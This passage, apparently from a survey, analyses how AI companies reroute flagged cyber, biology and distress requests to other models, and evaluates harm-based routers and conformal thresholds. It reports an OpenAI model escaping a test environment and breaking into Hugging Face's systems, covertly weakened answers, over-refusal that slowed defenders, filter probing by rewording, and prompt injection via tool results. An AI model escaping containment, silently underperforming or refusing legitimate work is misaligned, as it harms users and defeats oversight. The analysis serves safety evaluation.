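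Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the original safeguard as a default to a less capable model, but the quoted passage says Fable would not fall back to a different model. This matters because a switch would show up in a record of which model answered, while a weakened Fable would still be recorded as Fable. The flip rate would also miss a weakened answer, because Fable hasn't refused.

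An engineer who gets a poor design cannot tell whether the problem is hard, the idea is bad or the model is giving less help than it could. An open refusal would at least prompt the engineer to look for help elsewhere.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections to more than the secrecy of the limits. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to being underhandedly denied access to leading models for his work. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people building AI to fight cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. Anthropic answered such concerns by saying that the restrictions targeted a narrow set of tasks and would not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

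Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else. On this view, the safeguard would increase Anthropic's lead rather than slow AI development. According to the system card, Anthropic was concerned about helping other developers build systems with similar risks and weaker safeguards. That is a reason to restrict competitors, but it doesn't answer Howard's point about Anthropic's own work.

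Anthropic changed the policy the day after launch and apologised. The company said, in an explanation Willison also quotes, that it had chosen hidden safeguards because people can probe visible ones. A user who sees every flag can reword the request until no flag appears, so a visible filter has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. With a hidden filter, the company could target fewer requests and release the model sooner with few false positives.

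The probing argument is sound, but a hidden safeguard also hides the same information from honest users, who are the most likely to need it because they have no reason to suspect that the answer is deliberately bad. Anthropic now sends these requests to an Opus model with a visible notice, and API users get a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as a result. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

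### Current practice

Anthropic kept the visible design for later Claude models and extended it to the Opus line. The table combines the help page for Fable with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

| Model the user chose | Flagged cyber request | Flagged biology request | Frontier model development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
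| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | an Opus model | may go to an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no switch | no switch | blocked |

The model that receives a flagged request depends on the subject. Fable sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Opus 5 sends its own riskier cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so if Fable sent cyber requests to Opus 5, some would have to move again. Anthropic explains the choice for biology by saying that Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 but can't match Fable on long, real-world research tasks that could lead to serious risk. Even when Opus 5 doesn't switch models, it doesn't answer everything, since its biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8.

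Filters need to match a model's abilities rather than its product name, as Opus 5.5 shows. Its biology classifiers resemble Fable's because its abilities grew. In the results published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% on a protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. It also scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on a test of cyberattack scenarios, 67.6% to 61.7%. If Anthropic had reserved the strict filters for its top product line, a more capable model would have had weaker protection.

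Fable 5.2, an even newer model, follows the same pattern in most Claude apps. Flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, while API customers have to configure their own fallback.

The outcome can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic uses "account trust signals" in its work to reduce mistaken flags on Opus, so two accounts may get different decisions on identical text. Security teams and life scientists can apply through verification programmes to use models with fewer restrictions in their field. This solves much of the problem for a verified biologist, but doesn't help a student, a hobbyist or a small laboratory that hasn't been accepted.

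In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. It now charges for them in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge adds little to the cost of probing with short prompts. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. An honest user whose question triggers one of these filters pays for both the blocked request and the Opus answer, though Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching. The company chose these categories because they have its lowest false positive rates. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output are still free, which implies that false positives are more common there.

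### OpenAI's handling of flagged cyber requests

OpenAI had used a similar design a few months earlier. It released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. When automated monitors detected suspicious cyber activity, the service sent that traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at such tasks. Legitimate security workers could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

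OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic, and at launch was still improving the notices that tell users about a switch. As with Claude, the notice matters because a programmer who doesn't know that a request went to GPT-5.2 may blame GPT-5.3-Codex or the task for the worse code.

With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI can pause a suspicious answer for a second check instead of changing the model. If the check finds nothing wrong, the original model can continue, so a false alarm may only delay the answer. Switching to a weaker model gives the user a weaker answer even when the flag was a mistake. However, the second check must be accurate enough to clear harmless requests, and someone still has to decide how to handle the requests it confirms as harmful.

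### Should safeguards match capability?

Both companies make refusals inconsistent on purpose. Anthropic's help pages state the principle directly, that safeguards should match what a model can do. The expected harm from a dangerous request depends on two things:

chance of an answer × extra help the answer gives.

"Extra help" means help beyond what the person could get elsewhere, for example from a search engine or another company's model. If Opus can add little to a cyberattack and Fable can add a lot, using the same safeguards for both would be too strict for Opus or too loose for Fable.

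This holds only if the weaker model's answers are much less useful to an attacker. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the system card suggests that this is true for cyberattacks. For biology, Anthropic reports that its scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time in blind comparisons. It also reports that Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects a virus's outer shell. These results show that the stronger model is better at research, but Opus might still give enough help to a skilled attacker who is missing only one step.

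In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of the security company Cisco Talos argues that filters on commercial models mainly slow down defenders, because attackers can use open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions. He points to an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response.

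The incident is strong evidence that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence against switching models. Hugging Face solved the problem with its own fallback after a refusal. An automatic switch to a capable model that didn't refuse might have saved time. But the Opus models also have cyber safeguards, so a fallback among one company's models could end in a second refusal. Defenders who can't risk this need verified access in advance or a model they control, which is roughly what Bianco recommends.

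Whether filters on Fable still slow down attackers depends on how far ahead of open models Fable is. Bianco believes open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If he is right, the "extra help" in the formula is small and the safeguards' drawbacks outweigh the harm they prevent. If Fable can still carry out attacks that open models can't, limiting it remains worthwhile even though attackers have other options. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't show whether the filters are worthwhile, because an attacker's best alternative may be an open model that never refuses.

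#### False positives

Even people who accept the principle may object to how broadly Anthropic applied it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, wrote that the safeguards were a little too "trigger-happy" at launch. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* counters that without the filters, the public would have had Opus for every request instead of Mythos, so a user who gets Opus 5% of the time is still better off than before.

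This is a good reply to the view that Anthropic should not have released Fable with fallbacks at all. It is less convincing as a defence of a particular filter, because a narrower filter is also an alternative to no release. The August update removed most biology fallbacks, and Anthropic judged the narrower filter safe enough. Many of the earlier switches were therefore avoidable in principle, although the company argues that it needed the extra weeks to find out which ones.

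Switching models too often may also drive people to leave the system. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they send the same work to another developer's model, that developer's refusals apply instead. When the work is harmless, Anthropic only loses a customer, but the other developer may check dangerous requests less carefully.

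#### Reproducibility

A user who repeats a request to Fable 5 may get a different model, even under the same product name, because the cybersecurity filter changed in July and the biology filter in August. Anthropic updated the biology filter first in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. So for a time, a basic biology question could get a Fable answer through one service and an Opus answer or a refusal through another.

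The same problem affects benchmark scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored 55.8% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic ran Fable with its normal safeguards, so Opus models completed most of the tasks that triggered a switch. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, tasks on which the safeguards intervened scored zero. A published score for Fable therefore reflects a group of models and the filter that chooses among them.

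Labels and usage records partly address this objection because they show which model wrote each reply. Researchers can also turn off automatic switching to keep Opus answers out of an experiment, but some results will then be missing. Neither measure lets them repeat a June experiment with the classifier used in June.

#### Disclosure

A visible notice is the obvious response to the complaint about silent substitution. The Claude app now provides one, but other companies' products may not. If a classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, a streamed API response begins with Opus's answer and does not signal the switch. The usage record identifies the model, but users see this only if the product's developer displays it. Anthropic's promise of a notice every time therefore covers users of its own apps more fully than people who use its models through other products.

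### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

The capability argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's other reason for switching, because the second model may well be stronger. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they apply safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. The jailbreak results described earlier, in which GPT-5 thinking did much better than the fast model, are consistent with the second claim.

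OpenAI began testing the system later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system routed each message separately and that any switch between models was temporary. Users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

ChatGPT switches models for a single reply, while Claude's fallback lasts for the rest of the conversation. In the earlier example of a 40-message conversation, a false alarm on the fifth message would affect one reply in ChatGPT and 36 in Claude. But ChatGPT can alternate between models several times in one conversation, which may be unpleasant for someone who is upset. Claude's app also announces the switch, while ChatGPT users had to suspect a switch and ask about it.

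Many of the complaints came from subscribers who preferred GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer style. They had paid for access to it and objected that ChatGPT replaced it without a clear notice or a way to opt out. Some reported switches after messages that were emotional but not dangerous. Turley compared the system to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending harder questions to reasoning models. The comparison explains how the switching works but doesn't address the complaint, because these subscribers had chosen GPT-4o themselves instead of letting ChatGPT choose a model.

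A better defence of overriding the user's choice is that a person in a crisis may prefer the model that agrees with them most, and that preference may be part of the danger. This justifies a switch when someone is at serious risk, but not for ordinary sadness, and it gives OpenAI no reason to hide the switch.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognise and support people in distress, and began sending sensitive parts of conversations to it instead of relying on slower reasoning models. OpenAI later reported that its automated tests rated 91% of the updated model's responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm as meeting its standards, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 model.

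These results compare two models but do not measure the routing. A person benefits from the better model only if the system recognises their message as sensitive. Suppose the default model meets the standard 77% of the time, the second model does so 91% of the time, and the system catches 80% of sensitive messages. The overall rate would be 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 77% = 88.2%, or lower if the system tends to miss the messages that the default model handles worst.

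OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which took away the choice that most of these users had been defending. It is less clear how often ChatGPT still changes models because of distress. The need for this should shrink as the default model gets better at handling these conversations. Anthropic can't retire its fallback in the same way, because misuse of Fable becomes more dangerous as the model improves.

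## Whether routing on predicted harm makes a system safer

Switching models after a flag helps only if the second model handles the flagged request better. For every request, a harm router predicts how likely each model in the pool is to give a harmful answer, then sends the request to the model with the lowest predicted chance.

Routing on predicted harm could in principle make a pool safer than any of its models. In the earlier example of two models and ten harmful requests, either model alone gives five harmful answers, while the best possible router gives one. Real harm routers have fallen far short of this on unfamiliar kinds of request. Most of their measured gain comes from consistently choosing one good model, which an operator can do without a router.

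### How a harm router chooses

To train a harm router, a developer sends the same harmful requests to every model in the pool and labels each response as harmful or harmless. The developer then trains a separate predictor for each model, which uses the text of a request to estimate the chance that the model's response will be harmful.

These predictions are often wrong, so a router may do better if it doesn't trust them fully. Bhatti and Vaddina use a weight w, between 0 and 1, that mixes the prediction for the current request with the model's average prediction over all requests:

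score of a model = w × prediction for this request + (1 − w) × the model's average prediction.

Suppose the predicted chance of a harmful answer averages 12% for model A and 20% for model B, but for a request to write a scam letter it is 30% for A and 10% for B.

| Weight | Score of model A | Score of model B | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 30% | 10% | B |
| w = 0.2 | 15.6% | 18% | A |
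| w = 0 | 12% | 20% | A |

At w = 1, the router chooses a model based entirely on its prediction for each request, while at w = 0 it chooses the same model every time.

### Choosing the comparison model

Comparing a harm router only with random choice overstates how much the router improves safety. In Bhatti and Vaddina's two-model pools, harmful requests got harmful answers about 33% of the time when the model was chosen at random and about 22% of the time when a router chose it. But always using a single model picked from past results gave a rate of 23%.

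The comparison should therefore be with the best fixed model, and the tester has to choose that model using the training data. Choosing it using the test answers gives it an unfair advantage, partly through luck. Suppose 44 models each have a true harmful compliance rate of 10%, and a tester sends each one 100 requests. The model that does best will typically show a rate of about 4%, although it is no safer than the others.

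The other advantage comes from changes in the requests. Here are invented rates for two models. The training data covers weapons and fraud, and the test covers copyright.

| | Weapons | Fraud | Training average | Copyright (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 6% | 5% | 40% |
| Model B | 10% | 12% | 11% | 5% |

An operator who has only the training data will choose A and get a rate of 40% on the copyright requests. A tester who looks at the test answers will choose B and report 5%. A router's rate of 30% would be better than A's but much worse than B's. Only the comparison with A is fair, because neither the operator's choice nor the router's training used any copyright requests.

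Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, studied the same problem with accuracy instead of harm. They chose the fixed model on one half of the data and tested on the other. With eight small open models, a perfect router that always picked a model with the right answer would have beaten the best fixed model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points on four benchmarks. The best real routers achieved 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the best real router gained 2.3 of a possible 30.7 points. After allowing for the number of routers and fixed models tried, Shihab and colleagues could not rule out that the true gain was zero.

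Choosing the best fixed model from the test results does not always inflate its accuracy. LLMRouterBench uses this method, but when Bhatti and Vaddina reanalysed the benchmark's 20-model pool, choosing a model without the test results gave the same accuracy.

### The test on 44 models

*False Floors*, an October 2026 preprint by Bhatti and Vaddina, applies this comparison to harm. It uses published results from HELM Safety, in which 44 models responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two judge models had labelled the responses, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted a response as harmful if either judge had labelled it harmful.

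They divided the requests into five parts, keeping each category within a single part. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, rotating the test part so that the router was always tested on categories absent from its training data. For each model, a simple statistical predictor estimated harm from the words and word pairs in the request. They set w on the training data and tested 200 random pools each of two, three and five models, along with the full pool of 44.

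The table shows harmful compliance rates. Those for the router are calculated from the published differences.

| Models in pool | Fixed model chosen on training data | Router | Fixed model chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.99% | 22.28% | 18.73% |
| 3 | 19.51% | 18.13% | 12.78% |
| 5 | 16.22% | 13.86% | 6.54% |
| 44 | 11.27% | 8.19% | 0.00% |

On average, the router did worse than the hindsight choice at every pool size but better than the fair choice, by 0.71 points with two models and 3.08 points with 44.

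The 0% for 44 models shows how misleading a comparison made in hindsight can be. In each part of the test, at least one model happened to give no harmful answers, and the comparison used such a model. Across all 393 requests, the lowest rate for any single model was 3.31%. Even a perfect router could only have tied with the hindsight choice, because no rate can be lower than 0%.

A larger pool also helped more than the router did. The fairly chosen fixed model's rate was 11.7 points lower when it was chosen from 44 models instead of two. An operator may therefore gain more by testing more models and choosing one than by routing between the first two.

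### Why the typical gain was zero

Despite the average gain, the router usually changed nothing. The median difference between the router and the fairly chosen fixed model was zero for every pool size. In a second run with 150 two-model pools, each tested on all five parts, the router's choice matched the fixed model for every request in 91.5% of the 750 cases. The average gain in this run was 1.55 points, all of it from the other 8.5% of cases, where the gain averaged about 18 points. The first run's average gain was less than half as large, so the average depends heavily on which pools are drawn.

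The router behaved this way because Bhatti and Vaddina set w to the value that worked best on training categories the predictor had not seen, which was almost always zero. At w = 0, the router picks the model with the lowest average predicted harm, usually the one with the lowest observed harm in training. When the two differed, the router's pick was often better. Choosing a different fixed model, rather than matching requests to models, accounts for 98.2% of the average gain with two models and all of it in larger pools.

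An identity in the preprint shows why a router that rarely departs from the fixed model can't gain much:

extra harm from routing = share of requests moved off the fixed model × average extra harm on those requests.

For example, suppose the fixed model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. A router moves 50 of the requests to other models, which give 12 harmful answers where the fixed model would have given 20. The average extra harm on the moved requests is 24% − 40% = −16 percentage points, so the extra harm overall is 0.05 × (−16) = −0.8 points, and the rate falls from 10% to 9.2%. Even if the other models had refused all 50, the rate would have fallen only to 8%.

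The same calculation explains the gain of 3.08 points with all 44 models. In three of the five test parts, the router chose the same model as the fixed comparison. In each of the other two, it sent every request to one other model, and harm fell by an average of 7.70 points. Averaged over the five parts, the gain is 2/5 × 7.70 = 3.08. This gain comes from only two model choices, which are too few to show that the method would work again.

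Moving requests between models can also increase harm. In a separate analysis of three-model pools, Bhatti and Vaddina grouped requests by how many models answered them harmfully. When fewer than 15% of models gave harmful answers, moving requests raised harm on those moved by an average of 0.7 points. When 50% to 70% did, it raised harm by 33 points. Part of this increase occurs because there is more harm to add on such requests, but the pattern remained after adjusting for this.

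### Predicting harm in new categories

The accuracy score used earlier for difficulty routers is called AUROC, and it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For a harm predictor, AUROC is the probability that a request gets a higher harm prediction if the model responds to it harmfully than a request to which the same model responds harmlessly.

The predictor scored 0.856 when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that the test categories also appeared in training, and 0.651 when they held out whole categories. In the random split, the predictor could learn, for example, that a certain model tends to comply with requests about copyright, and could recognise new copyright requests by their wording. With copyright held out, it had to rely on whatever those requests had in common with the other categories.

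Routing did much better on the random split. With two models, the router's rate was 2.41 points lower than even the hindsight choice's, and it used more than one model in most pools. Routing on predicted harm can therefore make a service safer as long as new requests resemble the training data. It helps least with a new kind of misuse, for which the operator has no past results.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good routing either. AUROC measures how well a predictor ranks different requests to one model, but the router has to compare different models on one request. In this invented example, the predictor has a perfect AUROC but the router still makes a mistake.

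| | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | predicted 30%, harmful | predicted 10%, harmless |
| Model B | predicted 50%, harmless | predicted 90%, harmful |

For each model, predicted harm is higher for the request that gets a harmful response, so the AUROC is 1. But predicted harm is lower for A than for B on both requests, so the router always chooses A and gets a harmful response to request 1, which it would have avoided by choosing B.

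Using simulated predictions, Bhatti and Vaddina estimated that a router with w = 1 would need an AUROC of about 0.786 with two models, or 0.684 with 44, to match the fairly chosen fixed model. The simple word-based predictor fell short of both. A text model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.690, barely above the lower figure, but Bhatti and Vaddina did not run a router with it. Reading requests with this larger model would add only about 1.2% to the price of a call to the cheapest model in the pool, so accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost.

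### Agents and cheaper models

A router has even less information about a danger that appears only after it has chosen a model. The benchmark AgentDojo tests agents on tasks in which a tool result contains an attacker's instructions. The router receives only the user's request, so it can't predict what the tool will return.

Bhatti and Vaddina calculated how much a perfect router could reduce harm if it had to choose a setup before the task began. The reduction was at most 1.05 points compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight, and 1.80 points compared with a fair choice. There was little room for improvement because one setup, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a harm rate of 0.21%.

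Bhatti and Vaddina's predictor reached an AUROC of 0.884 on 949 tasks, but tuning again set w to zero in all five parts. A good predictor has little use when one model is almost always the safest choice. The AgentDojo results can't show how routing would perform in a pool whose models have different weaknesses, and the filtering needed to compare all 28 setups left only one family of attacks. When the researchers removed the safest setups, a router beat the fair choice by 2.88 points, but it completed fewer tasks. They don't count this as a success because they used the test results to decide what to remove.

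The researchers also tried to save money on AgentDojo by sending requests to a cheap model unless the predicted risk was high. They call this a cascade, but it is a router in the terms used here because it chooses a model before any model responds. Of 96 versions, 16 did less harm than fixed models at the same planned budget, by at most 0.47 points. Of those 16, 13 also completed at least 70% of the tasks.

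In 12 of the 13 versions, the saving came from the cheap model, Meta-SecAlign, which on its own did no harm in the parts compared. Sending risky requests to the expensive model therefore raised harm in these versions from zero to 0.27%. Across all five parts, however, Meta-SecAlign's harm rate was 1.28%, compared with 1.49% for the fairly chosen fixed model.

In the thirteenth version, the cheap model alone had a rate of 5.94%, and sending risky requests elsewhere reduced it to 0.27%. Routing on predicted risk can therefore help when the cheap model is unsafe and the expensive one is not. An operator should still test the cheap model alone before attributing the system's safety to the router.

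### Low harm can mean too many refusals

A router that minimises only harm favours strict models. If one model in the pool refused everything, its predicted harm would be zero and it would receive every request.

In *False Floors*, as mentioned earlier, the lowest-harm model refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, which is a milder form of this problem. If the median model refused 5% of harmless requests, the lowest-harm model would refuse about 8%. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two judges disagreed widely about over-refusal. Their lists of the five best models on this measure had only one model in common.

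SCRouter, which Zhang and colleagues built and compared with the routers described earlier, tries to avoid this by predicting usefulness and security separately. It also estimates the chance p that a request is a security matter, and ranks each combination of model and length limit by

(1 − p) × predicted usefulness + p × predicted security,

with an adjustment for cost. For a wedding speech, p should be close to zero, so a model gains nothing by being strict. For a scam letter, p should be close to one. The hard cases are harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. If the router gives these a high p, it will favour the model most likely to refuse.

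SCRouter did much better on security questions than earlier routers. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and a perfect router 100, its medium-sized version scored 70.9 on questions from familiar sources and 49.8 on questions from new ones. R2-Router scored 39.1 and 0.3.

This is the best evidence for predicting security, but it is compatible with *False Floors*. The new sources covered the same subjects as the training data, such as cyberattacks and privacy, whereas Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole subjects. On a scale that starts at random choice, a router also earns points for gains that a fixed model could match. On a similar scale without cost, the fairly chosen fixed model in Bhatti and Vaddina's two-model pools would score roughly 58 and their router about 62. Without a fixed model's score for comparison, a reader can't tell how much of SCRouter's 49.8 comes from matching requests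 to models.

### Other judges and test sets

*False Floors* is a single preprint, and its main figures depend on which judge labels the responses. The two judges agreed on 82.8% of responses. The table shows how much the router reduced harm compared with the fairly chosen fixed model, in percentage points.

| Models in pool | Harmful if either judge says so | GPT judge alone | Llama judge alone |
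|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 44 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The 3.1-point gain in the full pool disappears under the GPT judge and shrinks to a third of its size under the Llama judge. The router tended to settle on one model under both judges, so that finding is better supported.

The advantage of hindsight also varies between test sets. With two models and whole groups of requests held out, it was 4.5 points on HELM's harmful requests, 0.8 on SORRY-Bench, 0.5 on AIR-Bench and 0.2 on HarmBench. Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted at least 2 points for AIR-Bench before they saw the data. Even on HELM, much of the effect came from the 100 copyright requests. Without them, holding out categories added 1.1 points to the advantage instead of 4.1. The choice of comparison can therefore determine whether a router looks successful, but the size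 of the effect on HELM does not indicate its size on other data.

Many of the models are old by late 2026, and the HELM requests are in English and mostly single messages. The main router was also simple. A stronger predictor trained on more categories might do better, especially in a pool whose models fail on different requests.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator can limit how often the weaker model fails instead of looking for the safest model for each request. Conformal calibration sets a threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit with a stated confidence.

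As a made-up example, suppose an operator wants to be 90% confident that the weaker model will give harmful answers to at most 5% of the harmful requests it receives. A predictor scores how safely the weaker model would answer each request, and requests that score above a threshold go to that model. The operator tries several thresholds on labelled harmful requests that were not used to train the predictor.

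| Threshold | Requests sent to the weaker model | Harmful answers | Observed rate | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The last column gives the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, the highest true rate of harmful answers at which a count as low as the one observed would still occur at least 10% of the time. At a threshold of 0.7, the observed rate is below 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.9%. The operator therefore chooses 0.8, the lowest threshold whose upper limit is below 5%.

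#### A router for maths and knowledge questions

Uddin and Bauer applied this method to a router that chooses between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4. "Safety" in their title refers to adequate answers, not refusals. They call a choice "unsafe" when Mixtral wrongly answers a question that GPT-4 would have answered correctly. They used a 90% confidence level.

| Test and method | Share sent to Mixtral | Failures among those | Chosen limit |
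|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 30% |
| School maths, ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 30% |
| General knowledge, conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 20% |
| General knowledge, ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 20% |

Conformal calibration kept failures below the limit on both tests, and saved 35% of the cost of GPT-4 on maths and 87% on general knowledge. Ordinary tuning, which picks a threshold from the observed failure rate alone, exceeded the limit on maths by 1.7 points. That is within the sampling error for a test of this size, so this one result doesn't show that ordinary tuning fails regularly. The conformal method adds a safety margin and a stated confidence level.

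Limits of 20% and 30% would be useless for dangerous requests. To limit harmful compliance, the label would also need to change so that every harmful answer from the weaker model counts as a failure. Uddin and Bauer count choosing the weaker model as safe when both models are wrong, since GPT-4 would have done no better. If an operator copied this rule for harm, a request that both models answered harmfully would count as safe.

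The guarantee also requires that failures become rarer as the threshold rises, because the method looks for the lowest threshold that passes. Uddin and Bauer found that failures almost always followed this pattern in their data, and they mention a stricter procedure that does not need the assumption.

#### An error budget for a cascade

A cascade can return a wrong answer at any stage, so one threshold is not enough. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a total error budget among the stages. If a stage accepts answers to 10 of every 100 requests and 2 of those answers are wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the budget. At most one stage accepts an answer to each request, so the stages' contributions add up to the total.

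For each stage, they run the complete cascade on n new labelled requests and count the wrong answers m that the stage accepts. The stage passes if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the stage's share of the budget.

Adding one imaginary error guards against small samples, but it also means that a strict limit needs a lot of data. To certify a stage for a harm rate of 0.1%, an operator would need at least 999 labelled requests, even if none of the answers were harmful.

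This guarantee is weaker than Uddin and Bauer's because it holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data. If half of all calibrations led to a 1% error rate and the other half to 9%, the average would meet a 5% limit, but an operator would have an even chance of exceeding it. Also, if no stage accepts an answer, the cascade returns the one with the highest confidence and does not count it against the error budget, even if it is wrong. This affected only 3 of 300 maths questions and none in the other two tests. A cascade for harmful requests would have to count these answers or refuse instead.

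Sun and colleagues tested three open models on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. They set the total budget at 45%, so the stages together could accept wrong answers on up to 45% of all requests. The table compares the certified cascade with its middle model alone. Costs are relative to a simple confidence-based router.

| Test | Cascade: accuracy, cost | Middle model alone: accuracy, cost |
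|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 83.3%, 1.29 | 85.0%, 1.10 |
| School maths | 75.3%, 1.11 | 86.7%, 1.05 |
| Everyday reasoning | 65.0%, 1.11 | 69.3%, 1.07 |

The middle model was more accurate and cheaper on all three tests. Choosing it after seeing the results also relies on hindsight, but the 11-point gap on maths is too large to be luck, and an operator would probably have found it with the calibration questions. A guarantee can limit a system's errors even when one of the system's own models would do better alone.

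#### When the requests change

Both guarantees depend on new requests coming from the same mix as the calibration data. Suppose an operator calibrates on weapons and fraud, and the weaker model gives harmful answers to 2.5% of the requests it receives. Later, copyright requests make up 20% of the harmful requests sent to that model, and it gives harmful answers to 30% of them. The overall rate becomes 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 30% = 8%, which is above the 5% limit. Nothing in the router would show the increase until someone labelled the new responses.

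Misuse is especially likely to break this assumption. School maths questions change slowly, but people who want a harmful answer look for requests that work and then repeat them, so the requests the router misjudges become a larger share of the total.

A guarantee for the whole mix can also hide a failure in one subject. If the rate is 2% for 95% of the requests and 60% for the other 5%, the overall rate is 4.9%, which is below the 5% limit. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge both problems, and Sun and colleagues leave changing requests to future work.

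An operator can test for this by borrowing the design of *False Floors*. The operator leaves out one category, sets the threshold on the rest, measures the harmful compliance rate on the omitted category, and repeats this for each category. The worst result roughly indicates how high the rate could be for a new kind of request, but it has no stated confidence level because the new kind may be unlike any category tested.
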